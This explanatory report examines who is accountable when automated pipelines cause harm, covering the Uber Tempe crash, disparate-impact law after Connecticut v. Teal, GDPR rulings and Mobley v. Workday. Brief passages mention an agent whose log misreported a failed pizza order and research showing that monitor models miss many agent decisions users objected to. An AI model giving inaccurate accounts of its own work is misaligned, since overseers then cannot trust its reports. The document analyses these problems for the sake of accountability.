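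| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Is looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "other" and "vehicle" | Is looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Is looking down |
| 1.5 | Returns to "other" and plans to steer around her | Is looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
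| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Is looking at the road |
| 0.02 | | Begins to steer |

Whenever the system reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, although Uber's operators routinely encountered them.

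Uber had added the one-second delay to stop the car from braking hard at false alarms. After the delay, Uber's system would brake hard only if that could prevent a collision, not if it could only soften one. The system gave the operator no warning when the delay began. Uber had also switched off Volvo's automatic braking during self-driving tests, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly, but an independent track test also found that Volvo's system avoided a dummy pedestrian or greatly reduced the car's speed.

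Records show that Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react. Vasquez looked up about one second before impact.

Uber had made such a lapse more likely and harder to notice. About five months earlier, it had cut the crew from two operators to one, who had to watch the road and record unusual events on a tablet. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video. Over about ten months, they identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule, most of them after someone had reported a problem. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked Vasquez's recordings before the crash. She had completed the route 73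 times in self-driving mode, and people monitor a system less carefully when it seldom fails, which is called automation complacency.

Vasquez's inattention and Uber's decision to switch off Volvo's braking were probably both causes under the but-for test, since changing either would probably have saved Herzberg. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

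The criminal case had a narrower focus. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and she pleaded not guilty, according to DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020). In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that prosecutors had declined to charge Uber. Vasquez's lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging program on another phone, and that Uber should share the blame for leaving her without a second operator.

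### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which blame falls on the nearest human, who had little control over the system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

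Tempe fits this description only in part. Vasquez had a clear view of the road, could take over at any moment and broke a rule against using a phone. But she had no say in how the car braked or how many people were in it, and Uber had made her its main protection in an emergency. The NTSB cites consistent research findings that people are very poor at monitoring automated systems for failures.

Marta's case is clearer in the six-step version, where the recruiter makes the final decision but sees only the finished page. Blaming the recruiter would protect whoever decided to leave out the CV.

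One way to distinguish the cases is to imagine a careful reviewer with the same information, time and authority. In Marta's case, this person would make the same mistake, so the fault lies in what the reviewer received. In Tempe, an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash, so some of the blame reasonably falls on Vasquez. But preventing the next crash depends on how many ordinary operators would stay attentive for hours under the same conditions. If most would not, replacing one operator with another would change little.

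### When review can work

Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, by the researchers behind the hiring experiment, argues that policies calling for a human in the loop fall short. But their results also give some support to human review. Participants chose White and non-White candidates at similar rates when they had no recommendation or a neutral one, and their judgement became biased only when the recommendations were biased. A company could have the recruiter record a provisional choice before seeing the AI's recommendation. Wilson and colleagues did not test this order in the same round, and it would take more of the recruiter's time. It would at least show how often the recommendation changes a decision.

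A reviewer needs enough time to check the output and act on it. No operator could have used an alert that came 0.2 seconds before impact. A recruiter with 100 summaries and one hour has 36 seconds for each, too little to open the CV and compare the dates. A company can calculate the time available for each review before it assigns the work.

The reviewer also needs evidence that is independent of the stage under review. In the failed pizza order, the log was the agent's own account, and only the cart showed what had actually happened. In research, such evidence is often missing. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) found that of 24 automated research systems, 83% came with published code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

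When there is too much evidence for a reviewer to read, another model can pick out the decisions worth checking, but such monitors are still unreliable. Sun and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, on 100 real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent did. With the best method, the leading models scored about 0.5 to 0.6 out of 1 at identifying the decision and finding the evidence for it. A reviewer who checked only what the monitor flagged would miss many decisions that users cared about.

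Finding an error is of little use if the reviewer can't stop the process. Magentic-UI requires a user's approval before the agent does something irreversible, and Vasquez could have braked at any time. But a recruiter who must justify every departure from the model's ranking, and never has to justify following it, has much less power in practice than the job description suggests.

Finally, the company has to measure the reviewer's performance. Uber had the cameras to do this but seldom used the recordings. After the crash, it restored the second operator and installed a camera that detects when the driver looks away for several seconds, alerts the driver and notifies a supervisor. The NTSB considered these changes a start on the problem. Uber also reduced its reliance on the operator by keeping Volvo's braking active and removing the one-second delay.

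A camera can measure a recruiter's attention but not the share of errors they catch. To estimate that share, a company can plant false figures in a few summaries and repeat the test over time to detect fatigue. If a recruiter catches six of ten planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 83%, so the company would need to combine results from several months or several recruiters to get a more precise estimate.

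## Does the law judge each stage or only the final result?

If a screening model rejects too many people from one group, the recruiter at the end of the pipeline could compensate by hiring more of that group's remaining candidates. The final figures would look fair, but the people the model rejected would still have lost their chance. The leading case on whether a fair final result is enough is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), which concerned a written test.

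### A failed test and a balanced result

Four Black employees of a Connecticut state agency had worked as provisional supervisors for almost two years. To keep the post, they first had to pass a written test, which 329 candidates took in December 1978. All four failed, and the state stopped considering them. They sued, arguing that the test excluded a disproportionate number of Black candidates and did not measure what the job required.

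The state promoted 46 of the people who had passed more than a year after the plaintiffs sued and about a month before the trial. It considered their past work, their supervisors' recommendations and, to a lesser extent, their seniority. It then applied what the appeals court called an affirmative-action program, though the state disputed that description. The third row below is calculated from the counts in the opinion.

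| | Black candidates | White candidates | Black rate ÷ white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the test | 48 | 259 | |
| Passed | 26 (54.2%) | 206 (79.5%) | 0.68 |
| Promoted, as a share of those who passed | 11 (42.3%) | 35 (17.0%) | 2.49 |
| Promoted, as a share of all who took the test | 11 (22.9%) | 35 (13.5%) | 1.70 |

The gap on the test is also much stronger evidence than the gap in promotions. Chance alone would produce a test gap this large less than once in a thousand times, but a promotion gap this large roughly one time in ten.

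Connecticut argued that the final result, or "bottom line", was a complete defence. The trial court agreed, the appeals court did not, and the Supreme Court rejected the defence by five votes to four. The justices left open whether the test was lawful, because the state could still try to show that it measured skills a supervisor needs.

### Individuals or groups

The case concerned Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to classify people in ways that deprive "any individual" of employment opportunities because of race, sex and certain other characteristics. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Court had interpreted this ban to cover disparate impact, which occurs when a requirement that applies equally to everyone disproportionately excludes one group and has no adequate connection to the job. An employer can be liable without intending to discriminate.

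Justice Brennan, writing for the majority in *Teal*, reasoned that the chance to compete for a promotion is itself an employment opportunity. Employees can therefore challenge a test that takes this chance away, even if the promotions turn out balanced. An employer also cannot make up for discriminating against one person by treating other members of the same group well. Brennan cited an earlier case in which women made up 75–80% of the people a company hired for a job, but this did not excuse its refusal to hire women with preschool children.

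In dissent, Justice Powell accepted that Title VII protects individuals but argued that disparate impact is a way of proving discrimination through group figures. Because the plaintiffs had relied on the pass rates of Black and white candidates at one stage, he thought they could not stop the state from answering with the same kind of figures for the whole process, which showed no harm to Black candidates as a group. He also warned that employers who could not afford to prove their tests were job related might drop them and hire by quota.

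Powell was right that group figures cannot identify which individuals suffered. If Black candidates had passed at the white rate, about 12 of the 22 who failed would have passed, but nobody can say which 12. The majority, however, used the figures only to decide whether the state had to justify its test. If the test measured nothing relevant, the state had no good reason to exclude any of the 22, or any of the 53 white candidates who failed.

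### When no single stage can exclude anyone

The majority repeatedly describes the Connecticut test as a pass-fail barrier. Powell noted in a footnote that an employer could avoid the ruling by combining the test result with other factors in a single decision. Nobody would then fail at the test stage, and he thought an applicant could claim disparate impact only if the final decisions were unequal. Connecticut could have used such a process to promote fewer Black candidates without liability. At equal promotion rates, about seven of the 46 promotions would have gone to Black candidates instead of 11.

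This is the compensatory design from personnel psychology, and an AI model's score could be one of the measures it combines. But a process can have a cut-off in practice even if nobody has set one. If a model ranks 1,000 applicants and the recruiter opens only the first 50 applications, the other 950 applicants are excluded just as if they had failed a test. One of those applicants could argue that the ranking is the kind of barrier the majority described, although *Teal* does not settle the point.

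The Civil Rights Act of 1991 later made the choice of stage more explicit. A plaintiff normally has to show that each particular practice they challenge causes a disparate impact. If the plaintiff can show that the parts of the decision process "are not capable of separation for analysis", the court may treat the whole process as one practice. An applicant would therefore have to show whether the screen, the test or the recruiter caused the disparity if the employer kept good records of each stage, while an employer whose stages cannot be separated might have to defend the whole system.

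### The Uniform Guidelines

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and three other federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978. The Guidelines contain the four-fifths rule and treat a selection procedure with an adverse impact as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it. Validation usually means showing through a study that the procedure predicts job performance or closely reflects the work.

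Under the Guidelines, an employer first checks whether the final result of the whole process shows an adverse impact. If it does, the employer should examine each part. If it does not, the agencies will not usually take action over a single part. Connecticut relied on this provision, but the majority noted that the agencies had described it as a matter of their own discretion, not a rule of law, and had said that a person rejected at one stage could still go to court. So a balanced final result could protect an employer from a government lawsuit but not from one by the rejected applicant.

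### The dispute in 2026

The Justice Department now considers the Guidelines unlawful. Its Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (9 June 2026) argues that they make employers liable for unequal results without regard to likely intent. Employers then have a reason to make decisions based on race to avoid being sued, and the opinion concludes that the government may not constitutionally put them under that pressure. It would keep disparate impact only as a way to uncover practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination.

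The 1991 statute sets out three steps for a disparate-impact case. The opinion interprets each step in the employer's favour, though it does not call for courts to ignore the statute.

| Step in the statute | The Justice Department's interpretation |
|---|---|
| The plaintiff shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact | The plaintiff must show from the first filing that this practice caused the gap, and not another practice or an outside factor |
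| The employer shows that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity | The practice only has to serve a valid business purpose rationally, and selection procedures such as aptitude tests are presumed to be job related |
| The plaintiff shows that the employer refuses an alternative with less impact | The plaintiff needs specific evidence that the alternative is available and equally effective |

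The first step makes it more important to separate the stages. An applicant who showed only that a company hires few people from one group would lose, because the gap could come from the CV screen, the test, the recruiter or the mix of people who applied. The second step would leave *Teal* formally in force but make it matter much less. Connecticut still could not use its balanced promotions as a defence, but it would hardly need to, because a court would start by presuming that the written test was job related.

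This interpretation is hard to reconcile with the older cases. In *Griggs*, the Court wrote that Congress was concerned with the consequences of employment practices and not simply with motives. The majority in *Teal* criticised the state for confusing discrimination with intent. The Office of Legal Counsel advises the executive branch, and courts do not have to follow it.

Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, defends disparate-impact law as one of the few existing tools for holding employers accountable for automated hiring. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) argues that AI systems can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer cannot adequately explain. She holds that the 1964 Act's test for any screening device, whether it measures what the job requires, applies equally well to a machine that scores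 CVs. Her argument bears most directly on the second step, because if courts presume that a screen is job related, an employer may never have to find out why its model rejects the people it does.

### What has changed so far

The federal personnel office, OPM, removed references to the Guidelines from its regulations on 31 July. According to HR Daily Advisor, the Labor Department rescinded its rules for federal contractors effective 26 October, including its only regulations that contained the Guidelines.

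The EEOC has been slower. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) describes two plans. One would rescind the Guidelines' interpretive parts, including the framework for validating a test, with a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027. The other, which still has to go through public comment, would end the duty to keep records that allow analysis by race, sex and ethnicity. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that by October the EEOC had sent a proposed rescission to the White House for review. The EEOC does not appear to have completed the rescission by early December.

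Even a completed rescission would leave Title VII, the 1991 amendments and *Teal* in force. Rejected applicants and state agencies could still bring disparate-impact claims, and employers could still defend a practice as job related. According to National Law Review, employers would lose the accepted method of proving job-relatedness, though courts might keep using the same validation principles. An employer that discarded its records once it no longer had to keep them could lose its best evidence.

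### An AI screener followed by a correction

Suppose 1,000 people from each of groups A and B apply to a company. Its AI screener passes 400 from group A and 280 from group B, a ratio of 0.70. The recruiter notices the gap and hires 20 from each group.

Powell would find no disparate impact, because the company hired 2% of each group. Under the majority's view, which is the law, any of the 720 people from group B whom the screener rejected could still challenge it. The company would have to show that the screener measures something the job requires, and the 20 people it hired from group B would not help it do so. Bower and colleagues' calculations let a preference at one stage cancel a bias at another, which *Teal* does not allow.

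The recruiter hired 5% of the remaining candidates from group A and 7.1% of those from group B. If the recruiter made this correction because of race, candidates from group A could sue for intentional discrimination. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven had discarded the results of a fire department promotion exam because white firefighters had done better than others. The Supreme Court held that this was unlawful because the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact.

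Employers also lost one defence for such corrections in July 2026, when the EEOC withdrew its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action (Venable, *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines*, 2026). The guidelines had protected employers that relied on them in good faith. The Supreme Court decisions allowing some voluntary programs do not depend on those guidelines.

It is safer for a company to examine the screener before using it and remove requirements that do not predict performance. This helps the people the screener would otherwise reject, without requiring anyone to choose candidates by race. But the Office of Legal Counsel regards even a neutral change as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. A company would therefore be in a stronger position if it could show that it changed the screener to make it more accurate.

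### When a score is already a decision

Under European data protection law, the treatment of an early stage depends instead on whether that stage has in effect decided the case. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. Exceptions apply, for instance when the person has explicitly consented, but they come with safeguards such as the right to have a human intervene.

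On 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21 (*SCHUFA*), the EU Court of Justice rejected a simple version of the argument that a pipeline ending with a person falls outside Article 22. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to meet their payment obligations and sells the scores to banks and other companies. After a lender refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had reached the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but treated the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It argued that its customers made the decisions and that it only supplied information.

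The Court interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. The calculation was automated, and its effect was significant because, according to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused consumer loans when the score was too low. The Court concluded that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

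The judges were concerned about a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal could count as a decision. SCHUFA would then not have to meet Article 22's requirements or provide the explanation the GDPR requires for automated decisions. The lender might have to provide one, but it generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, which could leave the applicant without an explanation. The ruling places the duty at the scoring stage, where SCHUFA has that information.

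The Court did not say how much reliance is enough, so the answer depends on the facts of each case. The same score could be a decision at one employer and only advice at another. In the hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues, participants followed a severely biased recommendation about 90% of the time for high-status jobs. That much reliance might well be enough, even though a person made every choice. The ruling fits Marta's case less well because *SCHUFA* concerns a probability calculated about a person. Her recruiter relied heavily on the summary, but the agent had misreported a fact and had not scored her.

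Two weeks later, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the ruling to a public employment service's program that estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work. Advisers made the final decision about which support group each person joined. The court held that the estimate could still be an automated decision if it was decisive for that choice.

In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice explained what people can ask to know about such a decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how her data had produced the result, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If the credit agency claims a trade secret, it has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which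 decides how much the customer may see.

The Court says one suitable form of explanation is to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. This is close to the but-for test of causation. If the same duty applied to Marta's summary, the company would have to tell her that she would have met the minimum with five years' experience instead of two, and she would see at once that the two-year figure was wrong.

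## Who answers when different organisations run the stages?

*Teal* and *SCHUFA* concern which stage a court may examine. A rejected applicant also has to know whom to sue, and the stages of a pipeline often belong to different organisations. Suppose the hiring company rents its CV screen from one vendor and its test from another. A third vendor supplies the summary agent, which runs on a fourth company's language model. A consultancy connected the parts, and only the recruiter works for the hiring company.

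When Marta complains about the false figure in her summary, each party has a defence. The language model's developer did not know anyone would use it for hiring. The agent's vendor told its customers to check the summaries. The consultancy built what the contract specified, and the recruiter relied on the page.

### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this difficulty the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard, even in principle, to identify who is morally responsible for the outcome. One common response is to blame the person at the top, who may have known nothing about the decision. Another is to blame the whole group, but that treats an official who objected the same as one who pushed the decision through.

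Thompson prefers to ask whether each official contributed to the outcome and whether they have a good excuse, such as unavoidable ignorance. Sharing responsibility with others does not reduce an official's own, just as two stages can each have a degree of responsibility of 1.

Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), which lists many hands as one of four barriers to accountability. The others are treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and software companies claiming ownership of a program while disclaiming liability for it. One of her remedies is strict liability for defective consumer software, under which the producer pays even if nobody can prove it was careless.

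Cooper, Laufer, Nissenbaum and colleagues (2022) return to the four barriers in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* and argue that machine learning adds new difficulties. Marta's case suggests one such difficulty. Her summary agent makes occasional mistakes in no known pattern, so its vendor can describe the false figure as part of a normal error rate. No engineer could have found the mistake in advance, though one might have found a faulty line of code.

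### Algorithmic supply chains

Thompson's officials worked for one government, where a superior or an investigator could demand everyone's files. Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, examine systems that several companies run together, passing data between them. Each company controls its own part and often knows little about the companies beyond its direct suppliers and customers. Cobbe, Veale and Singh call the limit of what a company can see its accountability horizon.

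In the hiring example, the language model's developer might update the model on its own servers. The summary agent could then start to misread dates, even though neither its vendor nor the employer changed anything. The employer might not know which model the agent uses.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why a company at the end of an AI supply chain may not learn about a risk. A supplier may keep what it knows confidential, it may not realise that it has created a risk, or the risk may appear only when the suppliers' technologies interact. Researchers also know little about these relationships. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) finds that theoretical work on AI supply chains is well ahead of documentation of which organisations depend on which.

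### Liability for the final decision-maker

The simplest rule would make the employer answer for every decision, no matter who supplied the tools. Marta knows which company rejected her and would not have to find out which vendors it uses. The employer would have a reason to choose its vendors carefully and to give the recruiter enough time and evidence to catch mistakes. But it might also blame the recruiter, who could then become a moral crumple zone.

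The rule is weaker when a vendor could prevent the harm more cheaply. Suppose 500 employers use the same summary agent, and its errors do $2,000 of harm a year to each employer's applicants. An employer can prevent this with a check that costs $1,500 a year. If employers have to pay for the harm, each will buy the check, and together they will spend $750,000 a year. The vendor could remove the errors for $100,000, or $200 per employer, but no employer has much reason to pay for a repair that benefits the other 499.

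Contracts can partly correct this, for instance if the vendor agrees to reimburse employers for claims. But a small employer that buys from a large vendor may have to accept terms under which the employer reimburses the vendor.

### Liability for whoever controls the faulty stage

If the agent's vendor had to pay for the agent's errors, it would make the $100,000 repair. This rule gives the best incentives when a fault clearly belongs to one stage, but it requires Marta to prove which stage was at fault. That is difficult even with complete records. Marta has no records, and those that exist are spread across several companies.

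The standard of proof makes her position worse. Suppose the evidence suggests a 45% chance that a text-extraction program garbled her dates, a 35% chance that the agent misread them, and a 20% chance that the consultancy's software dropped a line. A different company supplied each part. In an ordinary civil case, Marta has to show that a defendant more likely than not caused the harm. She would lose against all three, even though one of their products caused the error.

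Courts have sometimes shifted the burden of proof in such cases. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters had carelessly fired towards a third man, who could not show whose shot had injured his eye. The California Supreme Court held both liable unless one could prove the shot was not his. Both hunters had been careless, but two of the three companies in Marta's case may have done nothing wrong.

Sometimes no single stage is faulty, as with Sharma and Molamohammadi's CV parser, which contributes to discrimination only when combined with other components. Each supplier could then produce a test showing no fault in its own component. A vendor and an employer can also share control of one stage.

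### Liability for whoever assembles and runs the pipeline

Another rule would place liability on the operator, the organisation that chooses the components, connects them and decides what each stage receives. Marta would have to show that the pipeline produced a false figure, but not where the figure came from. The operator is also best placed to test the whole process, record what passes between stages and notice that the recruiter never sees the CV.

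The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a report by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, recommends that whoever operates the orchestration layer in a chain of AI agents maintain oversight across the chain. The orchestration layer is the software that assigns work to agents and passes on their results. The report describes responsibility for managing agents' risks as spread across developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects, none of which can ensure safety alone (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026). The recommendation concerns good practice and creates no legal liability.

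An operator can oversee only what its suppliers disclose. If the agent's vendor refuses to say when the underlying model changes, the operator can test the agent's output but cannot prevent the change. Operators therefore need contracts that give them access to logs, notice of updates and help with investigations.

It may also be unclear who the operator is. In the example, the consultancy assembled the pipeline and the employer runs it. If the employer had instead bought a complete hiring suite and kept its default settings, the vendor would have made most of the important choices.

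### Joint liability

Under joint and several liability, Marta could recover all her losses from any company that was liable, and that company could then seek contributions from the others. Suppose a court awards her $30,000 and assigns 50% of the responsibility to the agent's vendor, 30% to the consultancy and 20% to the employer. She could collect the full sum from the employer, which could recover $15,000 from the vendor and $9,000 from the consultancy. If the vendor were bankrupt, the employer would bear the missing $15,000, whereas Marta would bear it if each company were liable only for its own share.

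European data protection law already has a rule of this kind. Under Article 82 of the GDPR, every company responsible for damage from unlawful data processing is liable for all of it. A company escapes liability only by proving that it was in no way responsible. This helps with the 45–35–20 problem because each company has to explain its own stage. However, a company that only processes data on another's instructions has narrower liability, so the rule would not cover every supplier.

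Joint liability also has drawbacks. A wealthy company with a small share of the blame may have to pay the other companies' shares of the damages. Each company may also buy its own check, even if, as in Singh and Pawar's experiment, the later checks catch almost nothing new.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes allocating responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm. These are sensible criteria for dividing the $30,000 between companies that can inspect one another's records. They would work badly as a test Marta had to meet before receiving any money, because she has the least access to the facts.

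### *Mobley v. Workday*

An American lawsuit is testing whether a vendor can be liable alongside the employers that use its software. Workday sells a platform that employers use to collect and process job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through it since 2017 and got none of them. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. In 2023 he sued Workday, rather than the employers, for discrimination based on race, age and disability.

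In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed part of the case to continue. Federal discrimination laws define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Judge Rita Lin held that a vendor can be such an agent if employers delegate a traditional function to it, such as rejecting applicants, whether a person or a program carries it out.

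Workday argued that the word "agent" makes employers liable for what their agents do, but does not make the agents themselves liable. Lin replied with a hypothetical in which a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, and the employers do not know what it does. The employers would lack the intent to discriminate, so on Workday's reading nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

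Whether the theory applies depends on what the software does. Workday had compared itself to Microsoft, which does not become a tax preparer when someone calculates taxes in its spreadsheet program. According to Lexis Legal News, the EEOC answered that a spreadsheet does not decide anything about a person's taxes, while Mobley alleges that Workday's system decides whom to reject. Lin similarly reasoned that if an employer sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and drops everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not an agent, because the program takes no part in choosing whom to hire.

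By this reasoning, the vendor of the CV screen in the hiring example would probably be an agent. The case against the summary agent's vendor is weaker, since its software neither scores nor rejects anyone. Marta would also need evidence of discrimination, because these laws do not cover ordinary mistakes. She might have some if the summary agent misreads long careers more often than short ones, which would mostly harm older applicants.

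Lin dismissed the claim that Workday is an employment agency, because Mobley had not plausibly alleged that it finds candidates for employers. She also dismissed the intentional discrimination claims, leaving only those for disparate impact. At this stage a judge has to treat the plaintiff's factual allegations as true, so the ruling does not establish that Workday's software rejected Mobley or that the software is biased.

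### A nationwide group of applicants

The same court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (May 2025) allowed the age claim to proceed for a nationwide group. The group includes people aged 40 or over who have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and whom Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend. The result must also have reached the employer or led to an automatic rejection. The order's only immediate effect was that these people could receive a notice and choose to join.

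Workday objected that employers decide whether to switch on its AI features and how much weight to give them. Lin answered that older applicants all share the question of whether the system puts them at a disadvantage. If the bias comes from the employers' preferences, Workday can present evidence of that later. Applicants seeking a change in the system need to show only that they could not compete on an equal footing, not that they would have got a job. This is close to the majority's reasoning in *Teal*.

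Workday also warned about the size of the group, estimating that hundreds of millions of people might be able to join. Employers using its software had rejected 1.1 billion applications in the period. Lin did not accept that alleged discrimination could be too widespread for the victims to be notified.

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* recounts that in July 2025 Judge Lin added to the case applicants whom the HiredScore product had scored or screened. Workday had objected that it acquired HiredScore later and that the product used different algorithms. In December 2025 the court approved a plan for notifying applicants.

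### The rulings of 2026

On 22 June 2026 Judge Lin let claims against Workday under California's employment discrimination law proceed. Workday had argued that its liability must depend on that of its customers. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, explain that under this law an agent is directly liable for its own conduct. If the ruling stands, an applicant suing Workday will not first have to prove that each of a hundred employers broke the law.

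The plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs its screening tools from its California headquarters, and Lin held that this was enough to apply the state's law even to applicants and jobs elsewhere. In a statement quoted in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), Workday called the claims false. It said its tools do not make hiring decisions and consider only job qualifications, and that it rigorously tests its products to make sure they do not harm protected groups.

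The plaintiffs cannot use the data from those tests. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, report that on 29 May a magistrate judge held that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data because its lawyers had curated it. Confidentiality may encourage vendors to look for bias without fear of creating evidence against themselves, but it also means applicants have to build their own statistical case from whatever other records they can obtain.

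Workday then asked permission to appeal immediately on whether federal age discrimination law lets job applicants bring disparate-impact claims. Lin refused in July, according to Law360's page on *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, so a higher court may not decide that question for some time.

### Workday's case against a group lawsuit

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November Workday asked Lin to break up this group and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes based on race, sex, age and disability. In the two filings, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge".

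Workday argues that employers' own staff decide whom to reject, so a court would have to decide separately for each job whether Workday acted as the employer's agent. The three features at issue came from two companies, which trained them on different data, and each customer switches them on and configures them. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software. If Lin accepts this argument, applicants might have to bring separate cases about each employer, and few could afford to. Dividing the work among so many organisations would then protect Workday even if the agency theory is correct.

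Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined. The plaintiffs' statements describe applications to 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and almost 500 (about four in five) that had not, which supports Workday's point. But applicants could not have known this when they applied. In 2025 Workday acknowledged that it can see which customers have enabled AI features, so it is far better placed than applicants to find out whether its AI scored them.

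Workday adds that applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from employers with the feature on and employers with it off. This is a weak substitution test because most applications anywhere end in rejection or silence. A useful test would compare how often older and younger applicants advance with the feature on and with it off. The data the parties exchanged do not contain ages, though in 2025 Lin suggested graduation years as a substitute. The plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation.

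The hearing on both motions is set for 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.

### How the EU AI Act divides duties

The EU's AI Act assigns duties before any lawsuit. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. Systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates are generally high-risk, which brings the following main duties.

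| Matter | Provider, such as the CV screen's vendor | Deployer, such as the employer |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Check that training and test data are suitable | Make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative |
| Records | Build in automatic logging and document the system | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can oversee it | Assign people with the competence, training and authority to do so |
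| Problems | Monitor the system in use and correct faults | Follow the instructions, watch for risks and suspend use if necessary |
| Information | Give deployers clear instructions | Tell applicants that it uses the system in decisions about them |

Each party gets the duties that match what it controls. A vendor might still argue that these duties don't apply to its summary agent, because the Act exempts some systems that only prepare material for a human assessment. The exemption does not apply if the system profiles people, and assessing an applicant's suitability in a summary may well count as profiling.

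Article 25 makes another company the provider of a high-risk system in three situations:

- It puts its own name on the system.
- It modifies the system substantially.
- It changes the purpose of an AI system so that the system becomes high-risk.

An employer that retrains the CV screen on its own past hires, or uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants, could therefore become the system's provider. Moving a cut-off within the range the vendor's instructions allow probably would not have this effect.

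The original provider must then cooperate and supply the technical information the new provider needs, unless it clearly prohibited turning its system into a high-risk one. This gives a chatbot's developer a reason to forbid hiring uses in its terms. An employer that ignores the ban takes on all the provider's duties and has no right under Article 25 to the information it needs to fulfil them.

The Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its component suppliers on the information and technical access they will provide, though many free, open-source components are exempt. This could extend the accountability horizon a little. But the duties apply to individual AI systems. If an employer connects three products that each comply, the Act is less clear about who must test the combination, unless the combination itself counts as a new system with its own provider.

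None of these duties applies to hiring systems yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments in 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as machinery and medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028.

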